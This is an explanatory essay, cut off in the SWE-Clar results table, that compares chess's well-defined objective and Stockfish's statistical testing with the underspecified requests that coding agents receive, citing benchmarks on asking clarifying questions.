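# Clear goals in chess, unclear goals in software: how to evaluate AI on open-ended tasks

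## What makes an objective well defined

In artificial intelligence, an objective is whatever counts as success on a task, whether or not anyone has written it down. A specification is the written version, which may be incomplete or wrong. Researchers have long used board games as the model case of a well-defined objective because, as Epstein states in *Game Playing*, playing to win under unambiguous rules is a well-defined problem. Software is a harder case because people ask for programs in ordinary language and usually leave a good deal unsaid.

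Checkmate takes very little code to recognise. Under the laws of FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, a player wins by attacking the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. A program that can already list the legal moves in a position only has to test whether the king is under attack and whether the list is empty. If both are true, the attacker has won. If the list is empty but the king is not under attack, the game is a draw by stalemate.

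Suppose the owner of a small shop, who cannot read code, asks an AI system for a website where customers can book appointments. No pair of checks is enough to tell whether the website is a success. The owner hasn't specified whether customers pay when they book or when they arrive, or what happens if two people take the last free slot in the same second. The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open choices that success depends on.

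A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described the basic design. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those and so on to some depth, scores the positions at the end, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself (the minimax rule). In principle it could search to the end of the game and need no scoring. But a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a game of 40 moves a side contains around 10^120 lines of play, and Shannon calculated that a machine examining one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. The search therefore stops early and relies on an estimate. Shannon's illustration was a weighted sum of the differences between the two sides:

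f = Σ wᵢ (nᵢ − nᵢ′)

Here nᵢ is how many White has of feature i, nᵢ′ is how many Black has, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature. A queen weighs 9, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king weighs 200, so that its loss outweighs everything else on the board. Each legal move available to a side adds 0.1, and each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts 0.5 because it is a weakness.

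A score like this is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the objective. Shannon offered the smaller weights as rough guesses and thought that any chess principle probably has counterexamples. But a poor formula soon leads to lost games, which reveal the problem because chess also has a grader (whatever turns a result into a score) that does not depend on the formula.

A coding agent starts from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Other software connects the model to a computer so that it can read files, edit code and run commands. The output of each command goes back to the model, which then produces the next step. The rules of chess determine when a game is over, but this loop ends when the model outputs a message that the task is done. That message is no evidence that the owner will be satisfied, so somebody has to supply a grader, such as a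 set of automated tests, a human reviewer or a second model. Each of these is a proxy for the owner's satisfaction. A test can confirm that a booking for ten o'clock on Tuesday appears in the calendar, but not that the shop runs more smoothly, which is what the owner wanted.

### Four properties

The phrase "well defined" combines four properties that an objective can have separately. An objective is complete if every possible outcome has a value. It is easy to check if someone can find out that value without much time or effort. It is stable if it stays the same during the work, and it is independent of the person asking when the same result would count as success for anyone.

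The objective in chess is almost completely specified. Every finished game is a win, a draw or a loss, and Shannon pointed out that the same holds in principle for every position, since chess has no element of chance and both players have complete information. *What is AI?* (2024), a set of notes on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, puts chess among the artificial tasks that come with an objective built in, and contrasts them with real-world tasks, where it becomes harder and harder to state the objective completely and correctly. FIDE does concede in the preface to its laws that they cannot cover every situation, and it leaves room for the arbiter's judgement. But that judgement mostly concerns physical play, such as a faulty clock or the time to restore after someone has knocked pieces over, so there is little need for it when two engines play inside a computer.

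The booking request has two kinds of gaps. Sometimes the owner has a firm view but did not mention it, perhaps that nobody may book on a Sunday. The objective then exists, and only the specification is incomplete. In other cases, the owner has never thought about the matter and has no preference yet, for example about simultaneous bookings, so the objective itself is incomplete. *Designing Agents*, a chapter of an open AI textbook, treats informality as normal for a task and gives the example of delivering parcels "promptly", which does not specify how late a parcel may arrive.

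Chess is harder to check than its reputation suggests. The result of a game is usually easy to establish, although the laws declare a draw when no series of legal moves could lead to checkmate for either side, and confirming this in a blocked position may take a search. The quality of a single move is harder to judge. A best move exists, but proving which one it is can require the search that Shannon ruled out. Simon and Schaeffer (1992), in *The game of chess*, therefore attribute the whole difficulty of chess to computation. On the booking site, some requirements are much easier to check than others. A computer can verify in a moment that a page loads. To learn whether the site loses bookings on a busy Saturday, one has to simulate a busy Saturday or wait for one, and the effect on the shop's trade may take months to appear.

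Objectives also differ in stability. FIDE's General Assembly approved the current laws of chess in August 2022 and applied them from January 2023, so players had months of notice. Software clients change what they want in the middle of the job, often because they have just seen the first version. An owner who asks for reminder messages only after seeing a working calendar hasn't made a mistake, because the owner learned something new by seeing it.

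Everyone can also agree on the result in chess, because the loser, the arbiter and a spectator can all see that it is checkmate. In software, a hairdresser and a dentist could use the same words to ask for a site that handles appointments, but need different sites. Even within one shop, the owner may want every customer to pay a deposit, while the customers want to be able to cancel for free.

Many tasks have some of these properties but lack others. The best move in a difficult chess position is complete, stable and the same for everyone, but nobody may be able to check it. A client's wish for "a blue I like" is easy to check by asking the client, but it depends entirely on that client's taste. A single label hides these differences. For example, *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) applies the label "ill-defined task" wherever no fixed objective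 standard can determine success.

### Chess in the small and in the large

The classic argument against drawing a sharp line comes from Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, held that no formal definition of a well-structured problem is possible and listed six characteristics that a problem can have to a greater or lesser extent:

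1. There is a definite criterion for testing a proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between.
3. The solver can represent the possible moves from one state to another, including moves it might consider that turn out to be illegal.
4. The solver can represent any knowledge it might acquire about the problem.
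5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the solver's model predicts the effects with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Simon then argued that chess is not fully well structured. The best move is well defined in principle, but a real program instead picks the move with the highest approximate score, which may be far from the winning move. Moves in a real game also cannot be taken back, and the opponent often replies in ways the player did not predict, so the player has to keep redefining the problem. Simon concluded that choosing one move is well structured "in the small", but playing a whole game is by most criteria ill structured "in the large".

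Simon paired chess with the example of an architect designing a house. The client mentions a family size and a budget, but even a long conversation leaves most of the goal unstated. The missing requirements come up during the work. When the architect turns to the heating, they draw on memory and handbooks for an indoor temperature to maintain, a coldest likely day and a rate of heat loss through the walls, and for a while they have a well-structured problem to solve. But a later decision can break a requirement that an earlier one had met, without the architect noticing. Simon concluded that the size of the relevant store of knowledge may be all that separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones, and that AI would need no new kind of mechanism to move from the first to the second.

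A coding agent that adds cancellation emails to the booking site because most booking sites have them is behaving rather like Simon's architect. Whether a large neural network counts as one of his familiar mechanisms is debatable, but his general picture of how to solve problems has held up well. Judging the result is a separate matter. Checkmate stays the same however often a chess player redefines the problem, whereas the architect starts with no definite test for a finished house. In terms of the four properties, Simon's chess player has no easy way to check individual moves, while the architect lacks a complete goal. Computing power helps a great deal with the chess player's difficulty. Simon could still write of the "modest ability" of the best chess programs, but by the time of Epstein's paper, programs matched or beat the best humans at many board games. More computing power would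 not have helped the architect learn what the client wanted, although a better memory of past clients might have.

In the same year, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that problems of public policy, which they called "wicked", differ in kind from the "tame" problems of mathematics and chess. Their chess example was a player trying to force checkmate in five moves. This is a much narrower task than the whole game that Simon considered, which explains part of the apparent disagreement. To verify a claimed mate in five, one follows the attacker's prescribed moves against every defence. The defender moves four times, so with about 30 legal moves each time there are about 30^4, or 810,000, lines to check, which a computer can do quickly.

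Two of Rittel and Webber's contrasts carry over to software. The solver of a chess problem knows when it is solved, whereas a planner stops for reasons outside the problem, such as running out of money or patience. With a wicked problem, many parties are also entitled to judge the solution, but they judge it differently and none has the authority to set the rule. Other parts of the argument fit less well, because a booking site is a much tamer problem than the freeways and street crime they wrote about, though it never becomes as tame as a chess problem. A failed attempt at those planning problems leaves traces that nobody can undo, while a shop can try a booking page for a week and then remove it, though some customers may have been double-booked. The shop's owner can also settle a disagreement among staff about deposits, an authority no city planner has.

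### Programs that change their own requirements

Neither argument does much to explain why a software goal should change once the client has settled on it. Meir Lehman, who had studied IBM's programming process in the late 1960s, offered an explanation in a 1980 paper. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020) shares that paper's title and quotes it at length. Lehman sorted programs into three types. One type, the S-program, has a function that a specification defines completely, and the program is correct if it meets that specification. An example is a program that solves the eight queens puzzle, in which eight queens must be placed on a chessboard so that none attacks another.

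Lehman used a chess-playing program as his example of a P-program, the type that solves a real-world problem by approximation. *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (Expressions of Change, 2017) recounts his reasoning. The rules of chess are completely specified, and so is a procedure for perfect play, which is to build the tree of all possible continuations and apply minimax. But the tree is too large, so any practical program must approximate, and people then judge it by how well it plays. If it plays badly, they change the program, while the problem stays the same.

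E-programs mechanise a human or social activity. Lehman's examples include operating systems, stock trading and business administration, and the booking site is also an E-program. Lehman gave several reasons why such programs keep changing. Their specification rests on opinion and judgement from the start, and use exposes its weak points. The world the program models also changes independently of it. And the program alters the habits and expectations of the people around it, so that it becomes, in Lehman's words, "a part of the world it models". Once customers can book at midnight, some will book carelessly and fail to turn up, and the owner will want deposits. That requirement did not exist while everyone booked by telephone, so more care over the original request would not have prevented the change. Lehman and Ramil (2003), in *Software Evolution*, restated the point more broadly, writing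 that developing, installing and using a system changes both the application and the setting in which it operates.

Lehman also proposed numerical regularities in how large systems grow, but with weaker evidence. The first data came from a single IBM operating system, and Lehman and Ramil complained of a "paucity of data". The account of E-programs does not depend on these regularities, but it also does not predict how fast a program will need to change. A quiet shop's booking page might need few changes for years.

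Lehman also wrote, however, that it is always possible to keep dividing a P- or E-program until every module can be an S-program. For instance, deciding whether two appointments overlap is as exact a task as the eight queens puzzle. But somebody still has to use judgement to choose the modules and write a specification for each. A site built from correct modules can be useless to the shop, and Lehman noted that a program can be quite satisfactory in use even if it violates its specification.

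The difference between checkmate and the booking site may be one of kind, or it may only be how much work it takes to write the goal down. If it is only work, asking the owner more questions and writing a longer specification should keep narrowing the gap, and a capable enough agent could do most of that writing itself. This seems plausible for preferences the owner holds but did not mention, and for checks that are possible but take a lot of work. It is less plausible for preferences the owner forms only after using the site, or for questions the owner has no power to settle, such as what customers will tolerate. Neither Simon nor Lehman measured how much of an ordinary software request falls into each of these categories.

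## How game results train and test a chess engine

The rules of chess define a win, but developers of chess engines still face two problems. The result comes only at the end of a game, while the engine has to choose moves throughout it. And two versions of a good engine win almost equally often, so it is hard to tell which is better. To deal with both problems, developers have engines play enormous numbers of games and use the results first to train the engine's estimates of who will win, then to test each change to the program.

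### Search and evaluation

The leading engine is Stockfish, a free program that volunteers maintain. It searches the legal moves by minimax, as in Shannon's design, and uses alpha-beta pruning to reach the same answer with much less work. For example, the search may find that one move guarantees a score of +0.3, or about a third of a pawn. If it then finds a reply to a second move that lowers the score to −1, it skips the opponent's other replies to that move, because the second move is already worse than the first.

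How much work alpha-beta search saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking six half-moves ahead (three by each side) leads to 30^6, or 729 million, final positions. If the program always tried the best move first, alpha-beta would examine only about 54,000 of them. Developers therefore write a good deal of code to estimate which move to try first.

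Stockfish also skips lines that it has not proved to be bad. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes several of these shortcuts in the 2016 version. In null-move pruning, the program works out what would happen if it could pass, which the rules forbid. If the position would still be good enough after a pass, a real move would almost certainly do at least as well, so the program stops searching that line. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes things worse, so the program uses simple rules to avoid the shortcut in positions where zugzwang seems likely. The shortcut causes some mistakes but frees time for searching deeper elsewhere. It is very hard to tell from the code alone whether the time saved is worth the mistakes.

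The evaluation function estimates the result from the position where the search stops. Before using it, the program plays out any unfinished captures and checks, a step called quiescence search. Otherwise, a line that ended with a queen taking a protected pawn would seem to win a pawn, even though the opponent could take the queen on the next move. In 2016 the evaluation function still resembled Shannon's. It was a weighted sum of features such as mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

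Like Shannon's formula, this evaluation is only a proxy, and it often changes as the search goes deeper. But game results keep correcting it, and they also set its units. Stockfish displays its scores in pawns, and one "pawn" now means an advantage from which the engine wins half of its games against itself. In September 2026 the developers refitted that scale to 109 million positions from about 2 million games, according to *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a page on Next Chess Move, which tests each development version. A score that used to appear as 0.78 pawns now appears as roughly 1, but the refit did not affect the engine's moves.

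### AlphaZero's training loss

According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), every strong chess program until 2017 combined alpha-beta search with hand-written chess knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and random play, and learned from games against itself. Its designers described it in a 2017 preprint and a 2018 article in *Science*.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is p, a probability for each move. The other is v, an estimate of the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then runs many simulated lines from the position. It favours moves that have a high probability in p, that have led to high values of v so far, and that it has not yet visited often. The share of visits that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better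 than p because it draws on the search. AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the rules end the game with a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the prediction v was 0.6 and the side to move went on to win, the term is 0.16. It is 0.36 for a draw and 2.56 for a loss, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty.

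The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those from the search, and it is smallest when the two match. Suppose the search gave 80% of its visits to one move and 20% to another, while the network had given each move 50%. The term is then 0.69, but it would be 0.50 if the network had matched the search. Over time, the network learns to immediately suggest moves that previously took a search to find.

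The last term adds up the squares of all the weights and multiplies the sum by a small constant c. This keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the network to memorise particular games.

Only z, the game result, comes from the rules of chess. The probabilities in π come from AlphaZero's own search, which relies on the network's estimates, so the second term alone could train the network to copy its own errors. The first term trains v to match the results of finished games. If the network consistently overrates some type of position, the program will steer towards it and lose points, and training on those results will lower v for such positions.

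Silver and colleagues trained the chess network for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained program won 28 games and drew 72, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. That lead was gone by 2020, when the Stockfish developers estimated that their new version was 150 rating points stronger than the one that had lost.

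### How Stockfish trains its network

Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search but replaced its handcrafted evaluation with a neural network. Version 12, released in 2020, introduced a network small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor, and the developers attributed a large jump in strength to it. They removed the last of the handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, released in 2024, according to the Stockfish release notes.

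The training data for this network consists of positions with two labels each, namely the result of the game that the position came from and a score from some other evaluator. Sobczyk (2022), in *Basic training procedure (train.py)*, described a setting called lambda (λ) that mixes the two:

target = λ × (result expected from the score) + (1 − λ) × (actual result)

For example, suppose the score implies an expected result of 0.8 points, the game ended in a draw, worth 0.5, and λ is 0.7. The network then trains towards 0.71. Training would use only the score if λ were 1 and only the game result if λ were 0. The trainer's source file, *lightning module*, converts scores into expected results with an S-shaped curve and can change λ gradually during training.

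The scores come from Leela Chess Zero, an open project that follows AlphaZero's method. Stockfish began using a network trained on Leela's data in 2021 (Leela Chess Zero, *The importance of open data*, 2021). For Stockfish 19, the latest release, the developers trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

Much of what the Stockfish network learns is therefore another network's estimate, and it can learn Leela's errors too. Game results still provide a check at several points. Leela's networks learned from finished games. For some datasets, the trainer discards a portion of the positions where the score and the result disagree. A good training loss is also not enough for a new network to be accepted. It has to be tested in games because, as Sobczyk warned, the loss depends on the dataset and on how the trainer computes it, and a network occasionally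 comes out much weaker with no other symptom.

Developers also use game results to tune constants in the search, such as those that control how aggressively it prunes. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes a procedure in which the program plays two games between a version with a constant raised slightly and a version with it lowered, then moves the constant towards the winner's value, in proportion to wins minus losses. The steps get smaller over many pairs of games, and the constant settles. Developers don't have to know in advance which direction is better, or why. The full method (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) can adjust many constants at once.

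### Exact answers for small endings

An endgame tablebase stores the exact result, with best play, of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, counting kings and pawns, so an engine doesn't need to estimate the result of these positions. A program builds the tables by working backwards from checkmate. It lists all positions with a given set of pieces and marks each checkmate as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position already marked as lost for the opponent, and as lost if the side to move has legal moves but all of them lead to positions marked as won for the opponent. The program repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures and promotions lead to positions in tables the program has already finished.

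ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) describes the tables as perfect information on the positions they cover, where "better" and "worse" no longer apply because a move either keeps the result or changes it. The result still depends on the rules. Under the 50-move rule, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so some positions with a forced checkmate are draws in practice. The Stockfish developers call these "cursed" wins and note that they matter only in correspondence chess, where the rule does not apply.

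The tables grow very quickly with each extra piece, and a game starts with 32. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free seven-piece set, according to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Lichess' *Op1* describes a 2026 set that covers a large part of the practical eight-piece positions and takes up 63 tebibytes, roughly the capacity of a few dozen ordinary hard disks. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, de Man, posting as syzygy, describes a program he wrote that could in principle produce the full eight-piece set on normal hardware, but he does not expect anyone to finish the set before the end of 2030.

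Perfect knowledge of these endings adds very little strength. In a 50,000-game match reported in a forum thread called *Tablebase suggestion*, Stockfish without six-piece tables finished 1.26 rating points behind Stockfish with them, with a margin of error of 1.46. Presumably the search already gets the right result in most such endings. For everything outside the tables, developers have to compare whole engines by playing games.

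### How many games a small gain takes

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, set so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score of a match. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, players with equal ratings have an expected score of 0.5. AlphaZero's 28 wins and 72 draws gave it a score of 0.64, which corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points. The lead is small for a match without a loss because draws pull the score towards one half. Silver and colleagues noted that the many draws in high-level chess compress the rating scale. Some rankings of language models apply the same formula to people's votes.

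Stockfish 19, released on 5 September 2026, measured up to 44 Elo stronger than Stockfish 18, according to the release notes in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). By the Elo formula, it should score about 0.56 per game against its predecessor. The Stockfish developers had measured a gain of up to 46 Elo for version 18 over version 17. Gains of this size come mostly from many small improvements, each worth perhaps one or two points.

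Suppose a proposed change is worth 2 Elo. The new version's expected score against the old one is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.005)), or about 0.5029 points per game, only 0.0029 above an even score. If half the games are draws, the standard deviation of a single result is about 0.354. Even after 10,000 games, the standard error of the average score is about 0.0035, which is larger than that advantage.

A test can make two kinds of errors. A false pass is when a grader accepts a bad result, and a false fail is when it rejects a good one. To hold both to 5% in a test with a fixed number of games, the advantage must be about 3.29 standard errors, 1.645 for each kind of error. The number of games is then

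n = (3.29 × 0.3536 / 0.002878)² ≈ 163,000

According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, a fast game takes about half a minute on one processor core, so one core would need about eight weeks for this test. For version 15, in 2022, the developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200.

### Fishtest's sequential test

Stockfish's testing system, Fishtest, spreads the games over volunteers' computers. To reduce the number of games needed, it uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses about a change and stops as soon as the evidence favours one strongly enough. For an ordinary change, the first hypothesis is that it adds nothing to the engine's strength, and the second is that it adds a specified small amount.

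Fishtest updates the log-likelihood ratio as results come in. To calculate it, Fishtest divides the probability of the results so far under the second hypothesis by their probability under the first, then takes the natural logarithm. The ratio starts at zero, rises when the new version does well and falls when it does badly. With error rates of 5%, the test stops when the results are 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. The natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.94, so the change passes if the log-likelihood ratio reaches +2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94.

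The games come in pairs that begin from the same opening, and the two versions swap colours for the second game. White has an advantage. Of AlphaZero's 28 wins against Stockfish, 25 came in the 50 games it played with White. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* points out that the Elo formula ignores this advantage. Fishtest therefore scores each pair as a unit, with five possible totals from 0 to 2 points. If an opening is so good for White that White wins both games, the pair ends 1–1 and favours neither version.

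Fishtest states the two hypotheses in normalized Elo, which measures an advantage relative to the noise in the games. Normalized Elo is 347 × (s − 0.5)/σ, where s is the average score and σ is the standard deviation per game, which Fishtest estimates from the game pairs. If the draw rate or the openings change, the same advantage in ordinary Elo may take many more games to detect. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* explains that bounds in normalized Elo keep the expected length of a test the same despite such changes.

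A change accepted in February 2026 made Stockfish use more null-move pruning when its position was improving. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) gives the full counts for both stages of testing. The formula above converts those counts into the Elo gains in this table.

| | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each side | 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | 60 seconds, plus 0.6 per move |
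| Hypotheses (normalized Elo) | 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 2.5 |
| Games | 89,472 | 95,880 |
| Wins | 23,291 | 24,537 |
| Losses | 22,895 | 24,098 |
| Draws | 43,286 | 47,245 |
| Estimated gain | 1.5 Elo | 1.6 Elo |
| Final log-likelihood ratio | 2.94 | 2.96 |

In the short games, the new version won only 396 more games than it lost. The standard deviation of these results is 0.359 when the games are treated separately and 0.258 when they are treated in pairs. Because the number of games needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, pairing cuts that number almost in half.

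The final ratio can also be checked by hand. Let t be the advantage per game divided by σ, and let t₀ and t₁ be its values under the two hypotheses. After n games, the ratio is approximately

LLR ≈ (n/2)(t₁ − t₀)(2t − t₀ − t₁)

Here t is 0.00859, t₀ is zero, and t₁ is 2/347, or 0.00576. With n = 89,472 this gives 2.94, just enough to pass. A fixed-length test with the same two hypotheses and error rates would have needed about 327,000 games. The sequential test stopped much earlier because the measured gain was larger than the one in the second hypothesis. When the true gain exactly matches one of the hypotheses, the sequential test takes about 160,000 games on average.

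A single test is still unreliable when people submit thousands of changes. A worthless change has a 5% chance of passing the short test, but if its author submits five similar versions, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 23%. Stockfish therefore limits contributors to about four or five tries per idea. The second stage helps more, because its hypotheses are stricter. A change with no effect would pass both stages only about once in 1,700 attempts. At that rate, 13,000 worthless changes would produce about eight false passes, so most of the 200 changes kept in version 15 were probably real improvements.

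The estimated gain from a change is less reliable than the decision to accept it. Changes that pass are more likely to have had lucky results, so their estimates tend to be too high. Fishtest's developers therefore also play matches against a fixed older release, which usually show less progress than the sum of the individual estimates.

All of this lets developers confirm a gain of one or two points, too small for a human to notice over the board, without having to understand where it comes from. In August 2026, test results were enough for them to accept a network trained with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The change was mainly meant to make training cheaper. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) reports that the new network ran more slowly but did better when the engines had more time, and describes the cause as "unclear".

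### What the tests leave to people

The same network failed at Fishtest's usual short time control after 376,800 games, even though it only had to avoid making Stockfish noticeably weaker. When each side had a fixed number of positions to search instead of a time limit, the network passed a test with the same bounds after only 22,812 games, because its lower speed no longer put it at a disadvantage. It also passed at two much longer time controls. Which version is stronger therefore depends on how long the games last, and someone has to decide which length matters.

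The value of even a simple speedup depends on the time control. Stockfish's *Useful data* estimates that making the program 1% faster adds about 2.1 Elo in short games but only 1.4 in long ones. Fishtest relies heavily on fast games because they take less computing time, although people often use Stockfish to analyse a position for minutes or hours.

The choice of openings also affects the outcome. Strong engines draw so often from balanced positions that it is hard to tell from the games which one is better. In the model behind Stockfish's displayed scores, a position with an evaluation of exactly zero and most of the pieces still on the board has a 98.7% chance of ending in a draw. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* therefore recommends biased openings for strong engines, where one side starts with a clear advantage. But developers then accept changes that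 do well from those openings, and the Stockfish project warns that the gains may shrink when the engines play from a different set.

In most tests, the opponent is the previous version of Stockfish. This makes small differences easier to measure, but both versions may share a weakness that neither exploits. Superhuman Go programs have lost to odd strategies that ordinary opponents never tried. Elo also measures only differences between players, so a gain of 44 points does not show how far Stockfish is from perfect play.

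Some users care about things that barely affect the score. In November 2025 the developers accepted a change that helped Stockfish find forced checkmates. On a collection of 6,554 positions, the new version found 3,437 mates within a fixed amount of search, up from 3,337. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) shows that the change passed the short test but failed the long one. An engine that is already winning scores the same point whether or not it finds the quickest mate, but somebody using it to analyse a game may want to see that mate.

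Developers sometimes accept a small loss of strength to make the program simpler. In May 2026, Stockfish's developers removed a second, smaller network that the engine had used for some positions. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) records that the removal had failed two tests meant to check that it didn't weaken the engine. In one test, the loss was about half an Elo point over 386,998 very long games. According to the release notes for Stockfish 19, the removal improved play in positions where the small network had been weak. This can happen even when the average result over all games falls slightly.

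After an ordinary change passes the tests, a maintainer (a person responsible for that code) still has to review it. The change's author opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the codebase, and the maintainer merges it or sends it back. Stockfish's guidelines say that a complicated change needs a significant benefit and may still be refused. When a change only reorganises the code, games can show that nothing broke, but not whether the code is easier to read and maintain. The guidelines say this is a hard judgement that depends on the maintainer's experience, and that contributors shouldn't argue endlessly if the answer is no.

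## What a client's request leaves out

Somebody has to decide exactly what a booking site should do before anyone can test it as rigorously as Fishtest tests a chess engine. The client's request rarely specifies this. Suppose the shop owner, who takes payment when customers book, writes to the coding agent, "Customers who cancel a day ahead get their money back."

A receptionist could work from this sentence because they would ask the owner about odd cases as they came up, but a program needs rules for those cases in advance. The sentence leaves at least five questions open, each with at least two reasonable answers.

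| Choice | One program | Another program |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "a day ahead" | At least 24 hours before the appointment | Any time up to midnight the night before |
| Late cancellations | No refund | Half the price back |
| Timing of the refund | Immediately | After the owner approves it |
| Moved appointments | The original deadline still applies | The deadline moves with the appointment |
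| Cancellations by the shop | Automatic refund | Refund if the customer turns down a new date |

Combining these answers gives 2^5 = 32 programs that all fit the owner's wording but can produce very different outcomes for the same customer. Someone who cancels a Tuesday ten o'clock appointment at three on Monday afternoon, 19 hours ahead, gets a full refund only under the midnight rule. If the deadline moves with the appointment, a customer who wants to drop out an hour beforehand can move the booking to next month, cancel it the next day and get everything back. But a customer who cancels a week ahead gets a refund in all 32 programs, so testing that case would not reveal which one the agent had written.

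### Why requests are incomplete

Owners leave some things out of a request because they take them for granted. If this owner has always refunded customers when illness closed the shop, they probably wouldn't think to write that down. An agent can often guess such things from how other shops work, but it may guess wrong about this shop.

Other choices go unmentioned because the owner doesn't know they exist. Someone who has never written software has no reason to think about what happens to a deadline when an appointment moves. The agent may not notice either until it has looked at how the existing code stores appointments. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this. It tests models on 300 programming and database tasks that were complete until annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. One database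 task, for example, involves counting "quick" pit stops in motor races without a definition of quick. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

A request can also combine the wishes of people who disagree. The shop's bookkeeper may want to approve every refund while the receptionist wants refunds to go out at once, and the owner may pass on both wishes without noticing the conflict. Contradictions make up 22% of the gaps in HiL-Bench. In one, a requirement gives administrators a special privilege that guidance elsewhere denies them. Missing values account for another 42% and ambiguous wording for 36%. Trinh and colleagues controlled this mix when they assembled the tasks, so these percentages don't measure how often each kind of gap occurs in real requests.

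Finally, clients learn what they want by seeing a version, as the owner did with the reminder messages. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) describes working with a coding agent as defining the problem step by step. It cites an analysis of real sessions in which 41% of turns were pushback from the user. Some of that pushback was presumably about plain mistakes by the agent, so the figure doesn't measure how often users had discovered a new requirement. Many sessions are also short. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Titov, 2026) collected 4,782 sessions from professional software engineers, and only a third had three or more messages from the user.

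### Asking before coding

An agent can ask about choices on which the client already has a view. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps, using 100 tasks built from real jobs on Upwork, a platform where clients hire freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000 in total. The researchers started from 122 jobs with at least eight payment milestones and 20 messages, then kept those they could reproduce on a local computer and judge with automated tests. This ruled out design work that is hard to judge objectively.

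For each job, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the original request and the conversation between client and freelancer, and extracted the requirements that mattered for delivery. Two reviewers with industry experience checked that the requirements, questions and tests were consistent. In conversations where requirements came up after the initial request, an average of 69% of them appeared in the first quarter. Li and colleagues took this as support for studying early questions, although nearly a third came later.

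The coding agent receives the incomplete request and a folder of files. It can read the files and ask unlimited questions, but it must finish asking before it starts on the software. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model, plays the client. It has the complete requirements but is instructed to answer only what the agent asks. If the agent requests the whole specification, the simulated client asks which part it wants to discuss first. Another instance of Luna checks every reply for errors and for details that the agent didn't ask about. The checker sent back 561 of 4,418 replies at least once. In 46% of those cases the revision corrected an error, and in 3% it introduced one.

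When the agent has finished asking questions, the conversation is the starting point for two separate runs. In one, the agent writes the software with no further contact, and it passes a task only if the software passes every hidden test (an automated check that the agent cannot see while it works). In the other, the agent answers questions about what the software should do, 512 in total across the 100 tasks. A judge model gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a wrong one. Keeping the runs separate matters because a question can reveal a requirement. Li and colleagues also use refunds as an example. The agent might be asked which cancellations qualify, while the tests would check what the program does with approved and unapproved ones.

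| Model | Tasks passed | Understanding score | Individual requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 85.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 82.7% |
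| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

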